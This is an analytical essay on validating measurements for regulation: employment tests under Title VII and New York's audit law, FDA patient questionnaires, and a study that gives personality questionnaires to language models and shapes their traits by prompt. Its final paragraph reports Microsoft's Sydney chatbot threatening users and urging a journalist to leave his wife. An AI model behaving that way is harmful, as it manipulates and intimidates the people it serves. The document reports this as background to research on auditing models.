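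More importantly, the ratio doesn't measure validity, because its calculation doesn't include job performance. An employer who chose applicants by birth date would probably have a ratio close to 1, since people of every race and sex are born throughout the year, and would have no duty to validate the method. The test in the example, however, could have a ratio of 0.5 and still predict performance well, perhaps because one group had less access to the relevant training. Title VII protects groups against unequal exclusion, so it offers little help to an applicant rejected by a useless test that passes all groups at similar rates.

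The ratio also depends on where the employer sets the pass mark. Suppose two groups' scores on a test follow bell curves with the same spread, but their averages differ by half a standard deviation. If the employer passes 90% of the higher-scoring group, about 78% of the other group also pass, and the ratio is 0.87. If the employer passes only the top 10% of the higher-scoring group, fewer than 4% of the other group pass, and the ratio falls to 0.37, even though the test and the applicants are the same. A vendor therefore cannot supply one ratio that holds for all its customers, who may set different pass marks.

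For these reasons the four-fifths rule is better used to decide when to investigate a test than to decide whether the test is lawful. When the ratio is low, the agency asks for evidence that the test is valid, and the employer may keep the test only if that evidence is good enough.

### The Guidelines in 2026

Under a 1991 amendment to Title VII, once a worker shows that a particular practice has a disparate impact, the employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. The statute is still in force, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing this part of it. After an April 2025 executive order, the EEOC planned to close almost all complaints based solely on disparate impact by the end of September, leaving workers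 to sue on their own.

In June 2026 the Justice Department went further when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that the Guidelines, including their rules on validation, are unlawful. The opinion counts 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity, and cites a legal scholar who calls such requirements incomprehensible to the typical employer. It argues that the duty to validate in effect applies to nearly every employer, because nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, and that employers who want to avoid the expense will adjust their hiring by race.

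The opinion's main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* the Supreme Court held this unlawful because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to be liable if it used the results. The case supports the worry about incentives, since an employer can often remove a disparity in results more cheaply than it can find out whether the test is valid. But the Office of Legal Counsel's remedy removes most of the reason to find out. It would treat aptitude tests as "presumptively job-related" and require the employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Under that standard, Duke Power's belief that its tests would improve the workforce might have been enough.

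An opinion of this kind does not bind courts, but agencies have acted on it. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed the Guidelines from its hiring rules but kept a requirement that employment practices be job-related and based on sound job analysis. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the Labor Department's copy lapses on 26 October 2026. The EEOC's version, which matters most to private employers, was still in force on 16 October, when the agency sent the White House a rule to review that would withdraw that version's interpretive parts. The EEOC expected to finish the rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027.

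Private workers will still be able to sue under Title VII, and employers will still have to show that a test is job-related, but without federal instructions on how to do so. Courts may continue to treat the Guidelines' principles as persuasive. New Jersey has written disparate-impact liability into its rules, and Illinois bans the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment.

### Personality tests and the polygraph

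Employers have long used personality questionnaires, like those Serapio-García and his co-authors adapted for language models, in hiring. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined decades of studies on how well various tests predict job performance. These studies usually cover only the people who were hired, whose scores tend to vary less than those of all applicants, and this lowers the correlation between scores and performance. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviewers overcorrected for this. The paper's revised correlations with job performance are 0.19 for conscientiousness, generally the most useful broad personality trait for predicting performance, 0.31 for cognitive ability tests (down from 0.51), and 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions.

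A correlation of 0.19 means that the scores account for less than 4% of the variation in performance. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a person from the top half on conscientiousness has about a 56% chance of being in the top half on performance, against 50% for someone picked at random. With a correlation of 0.42, the chance is about 64%. An employer filling thousands of posts might profit from the smaller advantage, but it is little help in judging one applicant. Applicants can also guess which answers an employer wants. Even so, a correlation of 0.19 would be statistically significant in a sample of about 110 employees, so a questionnaire with only slight validity can pass a test of significance. The Guidelines partly allow for this because they cover the usefulness of a procedure as well as its validity.

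Congress treated the polygraph differently. The machine records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 barred most private employers from using it on applicants, whatever evidence of validity they might offer. The Act makes exceptions for some security firms and companies that handle controlled drugs, and exempts government employers altogether.

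In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council thought most polygraph research was of low quality, and it found little evidence on screening, where the questions are vague and cover years of a person's life. It also reviewed studies in which examiners asked about a specific event, such as a staged theft. The median accuracy index in the laboratory studies was 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means, roughly, that if an examiner tested one liar and one truthful person, the liar would have the more suspicious reading 86% of the time. A conscientiousness score predicts job performance far less accurately, so the ban may look odd if judged by accuracy alone.

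Another problem with screening is that when offenders are rare, most of the people who fail may be innocent. The Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90. If examiners set it to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would also fail. Dishonest job applicants are presumably more common than spies, but even if 100 of 1,000 applicants were thieves, a test with the same error rates would fail 80 of them and about 144 honest people, so nearly two-thirds of those rejected would be innocent.

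The ban was easy to apply because it named the device. For the same reason, it did not cover other ways of testing honesty, and employers could still use written questionnaires. A duty to validate would have covered both the polygraph and the questionnaire, but someone would have had to judge the evidence for each.

### New York City's audits of automated hiring tools

Employers now use software to rank CVs and score video interviews. Amazon abandoned a CV scanner because it favoured men for technical jobs, according to The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination*. It did so partly because it compared applicants with the company's mostly male technical staff. The scanner might have looked valid if Amazon had checked it only against past hiring decisions, because it had learned the preference from those decisions.

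New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to regulate such tools and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer who uses an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement must have an independent auditor examine it for bias within the year before its use, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the ratio as under the four-fifths rule. If it scores them, the auditor divides the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample by the share in the highest-scoring group.

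Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though that figure might help someone sue under another law. The audit need not cover age or disability, or include evidence that the tool predicts job performance. Under the Guidelines, a finding of adverse impact is meant to lead to a demand for that evidence.

Using the median can hide the differences that decide who gets hired. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview.

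Compliance appears to have been poor from the start. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides privately whether its tool is covered. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law.

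The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in the two years from July 2023. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with automated hiring tools, three-quarters of their test calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Although the auditors' cases were not proven, the gap suggests that the department's reviews were not thorough.

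Supporters of the city's approach can argue that a simple ratio was at least enforceable. Any competent auditor can calculate it from a table of applicants, whereas a duty to prove validity would have brought expert witnesses and years of dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel makes the same complaint about the Guidelines. The argument has some merit, since nothing in Wright and colleagues' results or the Comptroller's suggests that calculating the ratio was the obstacle, and a harder audit would probably have produced even fewer reports.

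The ratio was simple, but inspectors could not enforce the law without knowing which employers owed an audit. Candidates could hardly report a tool that nobody had told them about. The Guidelines handle missing information better. They require employers to keep records of how their tests affect each group, and if an employer has none and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer an adverse impact. Under Local Law 144, an employer mostly avoids attention by publishing nothing, whereas publishing a bad ratio gives potential plaintiffs evidence. Even without a better measure, the city could improve enforcement by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses automated hiring tools and to explain any exemption it claims. Inspectors would then know where to look, although applicants would still not know whether the tools can pick good employees.

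## Patient questionnaires in drug approval

In the United States, a drug company cannot claim on a label that its drug relieves breathlessness unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the evidence. Doctors can measure how much air a patient blows out, but two patients with the same result may differ in how breathless they feel after climbing stairs. Companies therefore have to ask patients how they feel, and the FDA has to decide which questionnaires to trust. A drug company must submit its evidence before it can make the claim, whereas an employer usually defends a hiring test only after someone challenges it.

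The FDA's *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2009) explains how the agency judges patient questionnaires. It covers any report about a patient's health that comes directly from the patient, without a clinician interpreting the answer. The document is only guidance, so companies may use another approach that satisfies the law. But the law forbids false or misleading labels, and a company with an unconvincing questionnaire risks losing the claim on its label.

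### What the FDA asks of a questionnaire

The FDA looks first for content validity, which means that the questions cover what the company wants to make a claim about, as patients experience it. Developers interview patients who differ in severity, age and background until new interviews add nothing important. They then draft questions and ask patients to think aloud while answering, to check that they understand the words as intended. *Item selection, reliability and validity of the Shortness of Breath with Daily Activities (SOBDA) questionnaire* describes the development of a questionnaire on breathlessness in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting disease that narrows the airways. The developers held seven focus groups with 40 patients and then tested the draft questions in interviews with 37. If a questionnaire leaves out an important symptom, such as swollen legs in heart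 failure, good statistics cannot make up for it.

The FDA advises against asking patients whether they could do a task, because they may say yes about one they never do. It is better to ask whether they did a specific task, such as climbing stairs, and how hard it was. Questions about the present or the last few days are usually better than questions about the past month, since a patient who feels bad today is likely to remember the whole month as worse than it was.

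Once the content is settled, the developer checks reliability by retesting patients whose condition is stable, after enough time that they don't simply remember their answers. To show construct validity, it has to state in advance which correlations it expects and whether the scores will separate mild from severe cases. The FDA rarely expects criterion validity, which it defines narrowly as agreement with a "gold standard" measure of the same thing, because no such standard exists for a symptom that only the patient can feel. The agency can therefore regulate claims about unobservable things without a trusted measure to check the questionnaire against.

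A trial also needs a questionnaire that responds to change, and someone has to decide how much change matters, which statistical significance does not show. Suppose a trial has 2,000 patients in each group, and their scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20. If the drug group improves by 2 points more than the placebo group, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 trials, but patients may not notice the difference.

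The FDA prefers to compare the scores with an anchor, a measure that is easier to interpret. In one of its examples, the questionnaire asks how annoying patients find their incontinence, and the anchor is a 50% fall in the number of episodes they record in a diary. Another anchor could be patients' own ratings, at the end of the trial, of whether they have improved. If patients who call themselves "the same" have gained 3 points on average and those who call themselves "better" have gained 12, the difference of 9 points helps to define how much one patient must gain to count as having benefited. Both the rating and the questionnaire are self-reports, though, so a patient who knows she received the drug may exaggerate on both. The FDA therefore rarely accepts questionnaire-based claims from trials in which patients know their treatment.

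### Concept of interest and context of use

The FDA evaluates a questionnaire for a specific use rather than approving it as valid in general, and considers it "fit for purpose" if the evidence is sufficient for that use. The use is defined by what the scores measure (the concept of interest) and how and with whom the company will use them (the context of use). The FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), the third in a planned series of four guidance documents, includes in the context the patients' disease and its severity, the trial's design, where and how patients answer, and how the company will turn the scores into an endpoint. An endpoint is the outcome that a trial compares between groups, such as the average symptom score over the seven days before the week-12 visit.

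Changing the patient population can change the concept a questionnaire measures. Adolescents can rate how much pain they feel, but a one-year-old can't. A parent can't feel the child's pain either, and the FDA discourages proxy reports, in which the parent estimates it. It suggests that parents instead record behaviour they can see, such as crying. The concept of interest is then pain behaviour, and the company has to argue separately that the behaviour reflects pain.

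Even among adults, the agency can define the context narrowly. The FDA's *Qualified Clinical Outcome Assessments (COA)* lists a depression questionnaire that the agency accepts for adult outpatients who have had a major depressive episode within the last six months and score above 18 on an established depression scale. The same questionnaire might work badly in a hospital ward where nearly everyone chooses the worst answer, because their scores could not show further decline. A trial may also miss a real benefit if most patients never do the activities the questionnaire covers.

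The claim must also be no broader than the concept. If a score for overall symptoms improves only because pain has improved, the FDA may allow a claim about pain but not one about symptoms in general. It rejects "quality of life" as a claim for a medical product, because the term covers matters unrelated to health and each patient decides what it means.

### From letter of intent to qualification

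Companies can make this case for one drug at a time, but the FDA also runs a programme that assesses instruments independently of any drug. It covers clinical outcome assessments, which include patient questionnaires, clinicians' ratings, observers' reports and performance tests such as a timed walk. FDA's *Clinical Outcome Assessment (COA) Qualification Program* defines qualification as a conclusion that an instrument's results can be relied on to measure a specific concept within the stated context of use. Any drug company may then use the instrument in that context without asking the FDA to reconsider its suitability, according to *FDA Clinical Outcome Assessment Qualification*, a glossary entry from ACRP, an association of clinical researchers.

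The developer, often a university or a partnership between public bodies and companies, first proposes the instrument in a letter of intent. In *Letter of Intent to Propose COA Qualification*, the FDA tells applicants not to include study protocols or results yet. If the FDA accepts the letter, the developer submits a qualification plan. The last submission is the full package, in which the FDA requires the instrument, the scoring method, the user manual, and the results of the patient interviews and statistical studies (*COA Full Qualification Package*). The agency aims to review the three submissions in three, six and ten months respectively, and it can reject an instrument at any stage.

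### The Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire

The cardiologist John Spertus and his colleagues published the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire, a 23-item questionnaire for heart failure patients, in 2000. He submitted it to the FDA for qualification in December 2015, and the agency qualified it in April 2020. Patients report how much trouble they have with six kinds of activity, from dressing to hurrying as if to catch a bus. They also report tiredness, breathlessness and swelling in their legs.

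FDA's *Qualification of the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire Clinical Summary Score* (2020) covers only three scores from Spertus's questionnaire, which measure symptoms, physical limitations, and the two combined. The questionnaire also has questions on social life and quality of life, but the FDA did not qualify scores for those. The context of use is adults with stage C or D heart failure, roughly from the first symptoms to the most advanced disease.

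For these scores and patients, the FDA found adequate evidence of content validity, reliability and construct validity. In two footnotes, it corrected the names of parts of the questionnaire. The "Symptom Frequency Domain" mostly measures how often symptoms limit what patients do, and the "Symptom Burden Domain" measures how much symptoms bother them. A company that relied on the names could have claimed that its drug made symptoms less frequent when patients had mostly reported that symptoms limited them less often.

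The FDA qualified the questionnaire after 20 years of use and more than four years in the programme. It accepted evidence about differences between patients at one time, but asked for more work on whether the scores follow changes in the same patient, which is what a drug trial has to measure. It also set no threshold for a meaningful change. Each company has to propose one and confirm it in its own trials, preferably before the large trial on which approval depends. A company that wants to use the questionnaire for a key endpoint must still talk to the FDA's reviewers.

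### Slow qualification and the alternative

The programme has qualified few instruments. In *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* (2025), Yang, Bousnina and colleagues at the drug company Genentech counted 86 submissions up to 10 October 2024. The FDA had qualified seven and rejected one at the final stage. Qualification took six years on average.

| Instrument | Condition | Qualified | Years taken |
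|---|---|---|---|
| EXACT | Bacterial flare-ups of chronic bronchitis in COPD | January 2014 | unclear |
| E-RS: COPD | Stable COPD | March 2016 | 5.0 |
| SMDDS | Major depression | November 2017 | 7.2 |
| NSCLC-SAQ | Non-small cell lung cancer | April 2018 | 6.7 |
| Asthma symptom diaries | Asthma | March 2019 | 8.4 |
| Kansas City questionnaire | Heart failure | April 2020 | 4.3 |
| DIBSS-C | Irritable bowel syndrome with constipation | December 2020 | 5.6 |

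All seven entered the programme before December 2016, when Congress gave it a statutory basis. By October 2024 the FDA had qualified none of the instruments submitted since. Yang and colleagues found that the agency missed its deadline in nearly half of its reviews. The three reviews took an average of 3.6, 8.4 and 12.5 months, or about two years in total, and the preliminary checks for completeness added a few months. The total is only rough, because the averages come from different sets of submissions. Still, it suggests that much of the six years went on the developers' own research, which faster reviews could not have shortened.

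The best reply to the criticism is that companies don't have to wait for qualification, since the FDA says they can use an instrument in an approval without it. A company can justify a questionnaire for one drug, and the agency asks for more evidence on the most uncertain points. The Kansas City questionnaire shows that this works. According to Yang and colleagues, companies used it in trials of at least five drugs before the FDA qualified it, beginning with eplerenone in 2003. One of the five, the heart drug tafamidis, has results from the questionnaire on its label.

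This reply addresses the delay but makes the purpose of qualification less clear. In 2017 a company asked about using one of the qualified COPD questionnaires for a secondary endpoint, an outcome ranked below a trial's main one. FDA staff recommended only exploratory use, because symptom questionnaires were "not reliable for studies of patient populations with moderate to severe disease". Yet the same drug's label reports results from the St George's Respiratory Questionnaire, which patients also fill in and which has never been through the qualification programme. As of October 2024, the FDA had not accepted any of the seven qualified instruments as the primary endpoint for a drug.

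Yang and colleagues report that the FDA's letters qualified all seven for "exploratory use". The Kansas City statement does not contain that phrase, but its reservations have a similar effect. Under a separate programme, the FDA's device division accepted the same questionnaire for primary and secondary endpoints. The two divisions may have had good reasons to differ, but a developer could reasonably wonder what benefit six years of work would bring.

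The separate route also has a drawback. When a company validates a questionnaire for its own drug, much of the evidence stays in that drug's file, and competitors can't easily build on it. *Inclusion of patient-reported outcome instruments in US FDA medical device marketing authorizations* found 174 questionnaires in one class of device approvals, of which 112 appeared in only one approval. Some developers may have written a new questionnaire even though a suitable one existed. When companies measure benefit in different ways, patients and doctors can't easily compare their products.

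### What made this possible

The FDA could set demanding standards partly because the patients are easy to define. A researcher can recruit adults with heart failure, interview them, test them twice and compare mild cases with severe ones. Patients are also the best available source of information about their own symptoms, such as breathlessness, even though they may misremember last week or hope to please the doctor. When patients can't report their symptoms, as with infants, the agency has to rely on observable signs.

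The agency also has the power to refuse all or part of what a company requests. It may approve a drug because it improves a physical measurement but keep a claim about symptoms off the label, or limit the claim to the one symptom that improved. A company that wants to market its drug on the basis of how patients feel therefore has a financial reason to pay for interviews and repeat tests. Like the duty to validate hiring tests, the ban on misleading labels could be imposed before there was an agreed measure.

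Random error also usually works against the company. The FDA notes that an unreliable questionnaire is unlikely to make a useless drug look effective and more likely to hide a real benefit. This gives the company a further reason to measure well. The incentive reverses when a company wants to show that its product does no harm, because an unreliable test may miss the harm. A developer trying to show that its chatbot does not manipulate users would be in that position, so a regulator could not rely on the developer's self-interest to produce a precise test.

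## The Cambridge and Google DeepMind personality test for language models

The FDA wants evidence that a questionnaire used by a drug company works for the patients who will answer it. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) looked for similar evidence about language models. They gave two established personality questionnaires to 18 models and checked the answers for reliability and validity by the standards psychologists apply to people. The 2023 paper was a preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, in 2025. Alphabet (Google's parent company) or one of its subsidiaries funded the work, and five of the nine authors were Alphabet employees.

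### The Big Five and the questionnaires

Both questionnaires measure the Big Five, the description of personality that psychologists cite most often. It grew partly out of research on the words people use to describe one another, based on the idea that a language will have words for the differences in character that matter most to its speakers. The five traits are extraversion (being sociable and energetic), agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (being prone to anxiety, anger and low moods) and openness to experience (being curious, imaginative and interested in art and ideas). Everyone falls somewhere on a scale for each trait. Some earlier studies of language models used the Myers-Briggs test instead, which Serapio-García and colleagues rejected because of doubts about its reliability and validity.

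The researchers' main questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, has 300 statements, 60 for each trait, such as "prefer variety to routine". The second, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 short descriptions, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". The respondent rates each item from 1 to 5. A trait's score is its average rating, with ratings reversed for statements that describe the trait's opposite. The researchers added 11 scales for things that correlate with the Big Five in people, bringing the total to 419 items. Two of these scales cover positive and negative emotions, four cover aggression, three cover values such as achievement, and two cover how creative respondents think they are.

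Earlier studies often gave a model a whole questionnaire at once, so each answer could depend on the ones before it. Serapio-García and colleagues presented every item separately. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and for Google's PaLM models the researchers compared the probabilities of the permitted answers. If "4" had a probability of 0.46 and "5" had 0.31, they recorded a 4. They did not have the same access to the other models' probabilities, so they used software that made each model choose its likeliest permitted answer. Recording only permitted answers makes the results easier to reproduce, but it also removes refusals and qualifications that a user might see. The researchers accept that freely written answers might reflect a model's behaviour more realistically.

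### 1,250 simulated respondents

Psychologists calculate reliability and validity across many respondents. To check whether two tests of extraversion agree, they need a pair of scores from each person, and the scores have to differ between people. A model that always gives its most likely answer to the same prompt produces only one pair of scores, which is not enough to calculate a correlation.

The researchers therefore varied the prompt. Each prompt told the model to respond as a fictional person described in one of 50 short biographies, taken from an existing collection. One of these people works in an animal shelter, loves mushroom ravioli and has never met their father. The biography was followed by one of five lead-ins, such as "Thinking about the statement", then the test item and one of five wordings of the answer scale. This gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents per model,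 each answering 419 items, for a total of 523,750 answers. The researchers used the same combinations in all the tests, so they could pair a respondent's extraversion score on the long questionnaire with its score on the short one.

The different wordings also served as a check on the test. If a model scored much lower on agreeableness when "Thinking about" changed to "Considering", the score would be worthless. The five lead-ins mean nearly the same thing, as do the five versions of the scale, so most of the differences between respondents presumably come from the biographies. Each biography occurs 25 times, so the study has far fewer than 1,250 independent respondents, and its significance tests make the results look stronger than they are.

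### Reliability

The study measured reliability by checking whether answers to the items for one trait fit together. The best-known coefficient for this is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. If answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If respondents who agree with one extraverted statement also tend to agree with the others, the total varies more and alpha rises towards 1. Alpha also rises with the number of items. With 60 equally variable items, an average correlation of just 0.1 between them gives an alpha of 0.87. The researchers therefore calculated two other coefficients and required all three to reach 0.70.

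GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had alphas between 0.95 and 0.97 on the long questionnaire. Base models, which developers have trained only to continue text, had much lower alphas. Those of PaLM 62B, a base model with 62 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. Alpha is negative when answers that should agree tend to go in opposite directions. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, had higher alphas than base models, and the larger ones generally had the highest. Mistral 7B Instruct, one of the smallest models, still had alphas of only 0.29 to 0.53 despite its instruction tuning.

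A high alpha means that a simulated respondent's answers are consistent with one another, but not that the score would be the same next month, after the developer has updated the model. The developers of a questionnaire like the one on heart failure test stable patients twice, but this study did not include a comparable repeat test.

### Whether the two questionnaires agree

The researchers checked convergent and discriminant validity using Campbell and Fiske's method of putting all the correlations in one table. The following example has three traits instead of five. The numbers are invented, but their averages match those for GPT-4o.

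| Long questionnaire | Short: extraversion | Short: agreeableness | Short: neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.46 |
| Agreeableness | 0.36 | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | −0.44 | 0.92 |

The diagonal shows the correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait. The average, (0.90 + 0.88 + 0.92) ÷ 3 = 0.90, is the convergent correlation. The other six cells compare different traits, and their average, ignoring the minus signs, is 0.42. The difference, 0.90 − 0.42 = 0.48, is the study's measure of discriminant validity. The researchers wanted a convergent correlation of at least 0.60 and a difference of at least 0.40.

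| Model | Type | Same trait | Different traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | instruction-tuned | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | instruction-tuned | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 70B | base | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
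| PaLM 62B | base | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |

(Some differences are 0.01 off because of rounding.)

GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for the same trait agree closely enough across the two questionnaires, but its scores for different traits correlate at 0.55, which is too high to meet the study's standard. The five traits are correlated in people too, but only weakly. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a respondent who scores as agreeable is likely to score as conscientious and calm too, so the questionnaires may partly be measuring how favourably the model describes a character overall. PaLM 62B does worse. Averaged over the five traits, its scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires are less closely related than its scores for different traits.

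All six base models failed. Either five or seven of the 12 instruction-tuned models reached a difference of 0.40, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. The summary table gives 0.39 for Llama 2-Chat 70B and 0.38 for GPT-4o mini, while a more detailed table gives 0.42 and 0.43. Such small discrepancies hardly matter to a researcher, but under a threshold rule they would determine whether the test counted as valid for those two models.

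The researchers also explored whether a statistical procedure that groups the 300 items by the models' answers would sort them into the five expected traits. It did so for more than 72% of the items with GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, but for fewer than 45% with Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, which just met the discriminant standard. The researchers treated this analysis with great caution, partly because repeated biographies with slightly different wording don't vary as a random sample of people would.

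### What the correlations apply to

The researchers calculated each of these correlations within a single model, treating each prompt as a respondent. Good results for GPT-4o therefore mean that the questionnaires can distinguish between characters GPT-4o plays, such as a shy student and a hard-drinking roofer, but not that they can distinguish GPT-4o from Llama 2-Chat. A regulator who wants to know which of two chatbots is less agreeable needs evidence that the questionnaires can distinguish between models. To test this, the researchers would have had to treat each model as one respondent, as Desai and colleagues did with their 53 models, and they would have had only 18.

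The study doesn't give a model a fixed score of its own. Flan-PaLM 540B had a median agreeableness of 3.89 on the short questionnaire, but the figure might have changed with another set of 50 biographies.

The 11 additional scales, which the study used as evidence of criterion validity, present a similar difficulty. Agreeable people tend to be less aggressive, and conscientious people tend to value achievement, conformity and security. The researchers checked whether these relationships appeared in the models' answers and were at least as strong as in people, which was mostly true of the larger instruction-tuned models. For example, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with achievement, 0.73 with conformity and 0.59 with security.

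But the aggression scale is another questionnaire, and the same model answered it under the same biography. One biography describes someone who is very shy and has trouble getting along with family. A model that has learned from its training text how such people describe themselves can score low on extraversion in both personality tests and high on hostility in the aggression scale. This is a real ability, which the base models mostly lacked, but it isn't evidence of how the model treats anyone. The researchers recognised that the questionnaires might agree because they share a format, so they added a writing task. Before running it, they had to produce models with clearly different personalities.

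### Shaping personality by prompt

The researchers set each trait by adding relevant adjectives to the biography. They adapted a list by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg and expanded it to 104 adjectives in opposite pairs, such as "silent" and "talkative" or "unkind" and "kind". With "a bit", "very" and "extremely", each pair gives nine levels, from "extremely silent" through "neither silent nor talkative" to "extremely talkative". For example, the person who likes gardening and baking pies might also be a bit introverted, a bit timid and a bit unadventurous.

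Each prompt set one of five traits to one of nine levels and included one of 50 biographies, which made 2,250 prompts. Twelve models answered the long questionnaire under each prompt. For 11 of the 12, the rank correlation between the level in the prompt and the resulting score averaged at least 0.80, where 1 means the two rank the prompts in exactly the same order. GPT-4o's median agreeableness rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.66 at the highest, on a scale of 1 to 5. Mistral 7B Instruct's scores moved by an average of only 0.78 points per trait. Scores were harder to shift when a prompt set all five traits at once to very high or very low, and GPT-4o's average shift fell from about 3.5 points to 2.5.

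Part of this success is unsurprising, because a model that has just read "I'm extremely talkative" doesn't have to infer much to rate a statement about enjoying company. The long questionnaire requires somewhat more inference than the short one would, because it relies less on trait adjectives. Traits the prompt did not mention mostly stayed the same, which also counts in the test's favour, though conscientiousness and neuroticism moved more than the others.

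The main consequence for regulation is that a personality score applies to a model with a particular prompt. A company that builds a product on GPT-4o usually adds its own instructions, and a few adjectives in them can move the model's agreeableness score across most of the scale. Regulators would therefore learn little from OpenAI's pre-release score about a companion chatbot that another company had instructed to be blunt and moody. The FDA handles this kind of problem by accepting a questionnaire only for a stated context of use. For a chatbot, that context would have to include the instructions the company gives the model.

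### The social media task

For the writing task, the researchers used the largest model from each of four families: Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o. They reused the 2,250 descriptions but replaced the questionnaire with a request for Facebook status updates about work, family, romance and other topics. They asked three of the models for 20 updates at a time and repeated each request 25 times, aiming for 1.125 million updates per model. The target for Flan-PaLM 540B was 225,000. Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained on people's status updates, then estimated the Big Five traits from the text.

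The questionnaire scores and the text scores correlated at 0.67 on average across the traits and models, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The trait level set in the prompt also predicted the text score, with average rank correlations ranging from 0.68 for Flan-PaLM 540B to 0.82 for GPT-4o. The weakest result was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B. When prompted for extremely high neuroticism, that model often used words such as "hate", "depressed" and "nervous", while prompts for extremely low neuroticism often produced "happy" and "relaxing".

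This is the study's best evidence on behaviour, because the model had to produce something other than a rating. It shows that a large model instructed to play an anxious person does so consistently in two formats. A developer who wants a chatbot with a stable character can use that result.

The correlation between the questionnaire and text scores is much weaker evidence that the questionnaire predicts behaviour, because the same description preceded both the questionnaire and the updates. Averaged over the four models, the level in the prompt correlated at about 0.95 with the questionnaire score and 0.77 with the text score. If the two scores had only the prompt in common, they would correlate at about 0.95 × 0.77 = 0.73, slightly above the 0.67 the researchers found. The comparison is rough, since the paper calculated the figures on different sets of prompts, but it suggests that someone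 who already knew the prompt might learn little about the text from the questionnaire.

The comparison with people favours the models because the prompts told them what personality to display, an instruction the people in the earlier research did not get. The prompts also deliberately covered both extremes of every trait, and a wide spread of scores raises a correlation, just as the narrow spread among hired applicants lowers it in studies of hiring tests.

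The task also made it fairly clear what the researchers wanted, because it told the model that each update must "reflect the person's character and description". The paper suggests that biased training data may explain some striking examples, including conservative political opinions in updates by characters with extremely low openness. It seems to overlook its own prompt for that level, which described the character as "extremely socially conservative" and would be enough to produce those opinions.

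Writing status updates as a fictional person is also quite different from the behaviour that worries regulators. A model playing an agreeable character writes that he loves his mother and thinks honesty matters, but this doesn't show whether the same model would insult a customer, flatter someone with a delusion or press a lonely user to stay online. Each request was a single exchange, and the paper acknowledges that later studies should use longer conversations and tasks aimed at particular traits. In a later test of 25 models, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (Contreras, 2026) found that even a questionnaire built for language models did not predict what they did.

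### The proposal to audit models before release

Serapio-García and colleagues call their method a "construct validated auditing tool" and suggest that developers could use it to predict toxic behaviour before they release a model. If very low agreeableness goes with abusive language, a low score would be an early warning, and the developer could adjust the model. The code and data are public, so an outside auditor could repeat the work. As background to the study, St John's College, Cambridge, cites Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, which in 2023 threatened users and encouraged a journalist to leave his wife.

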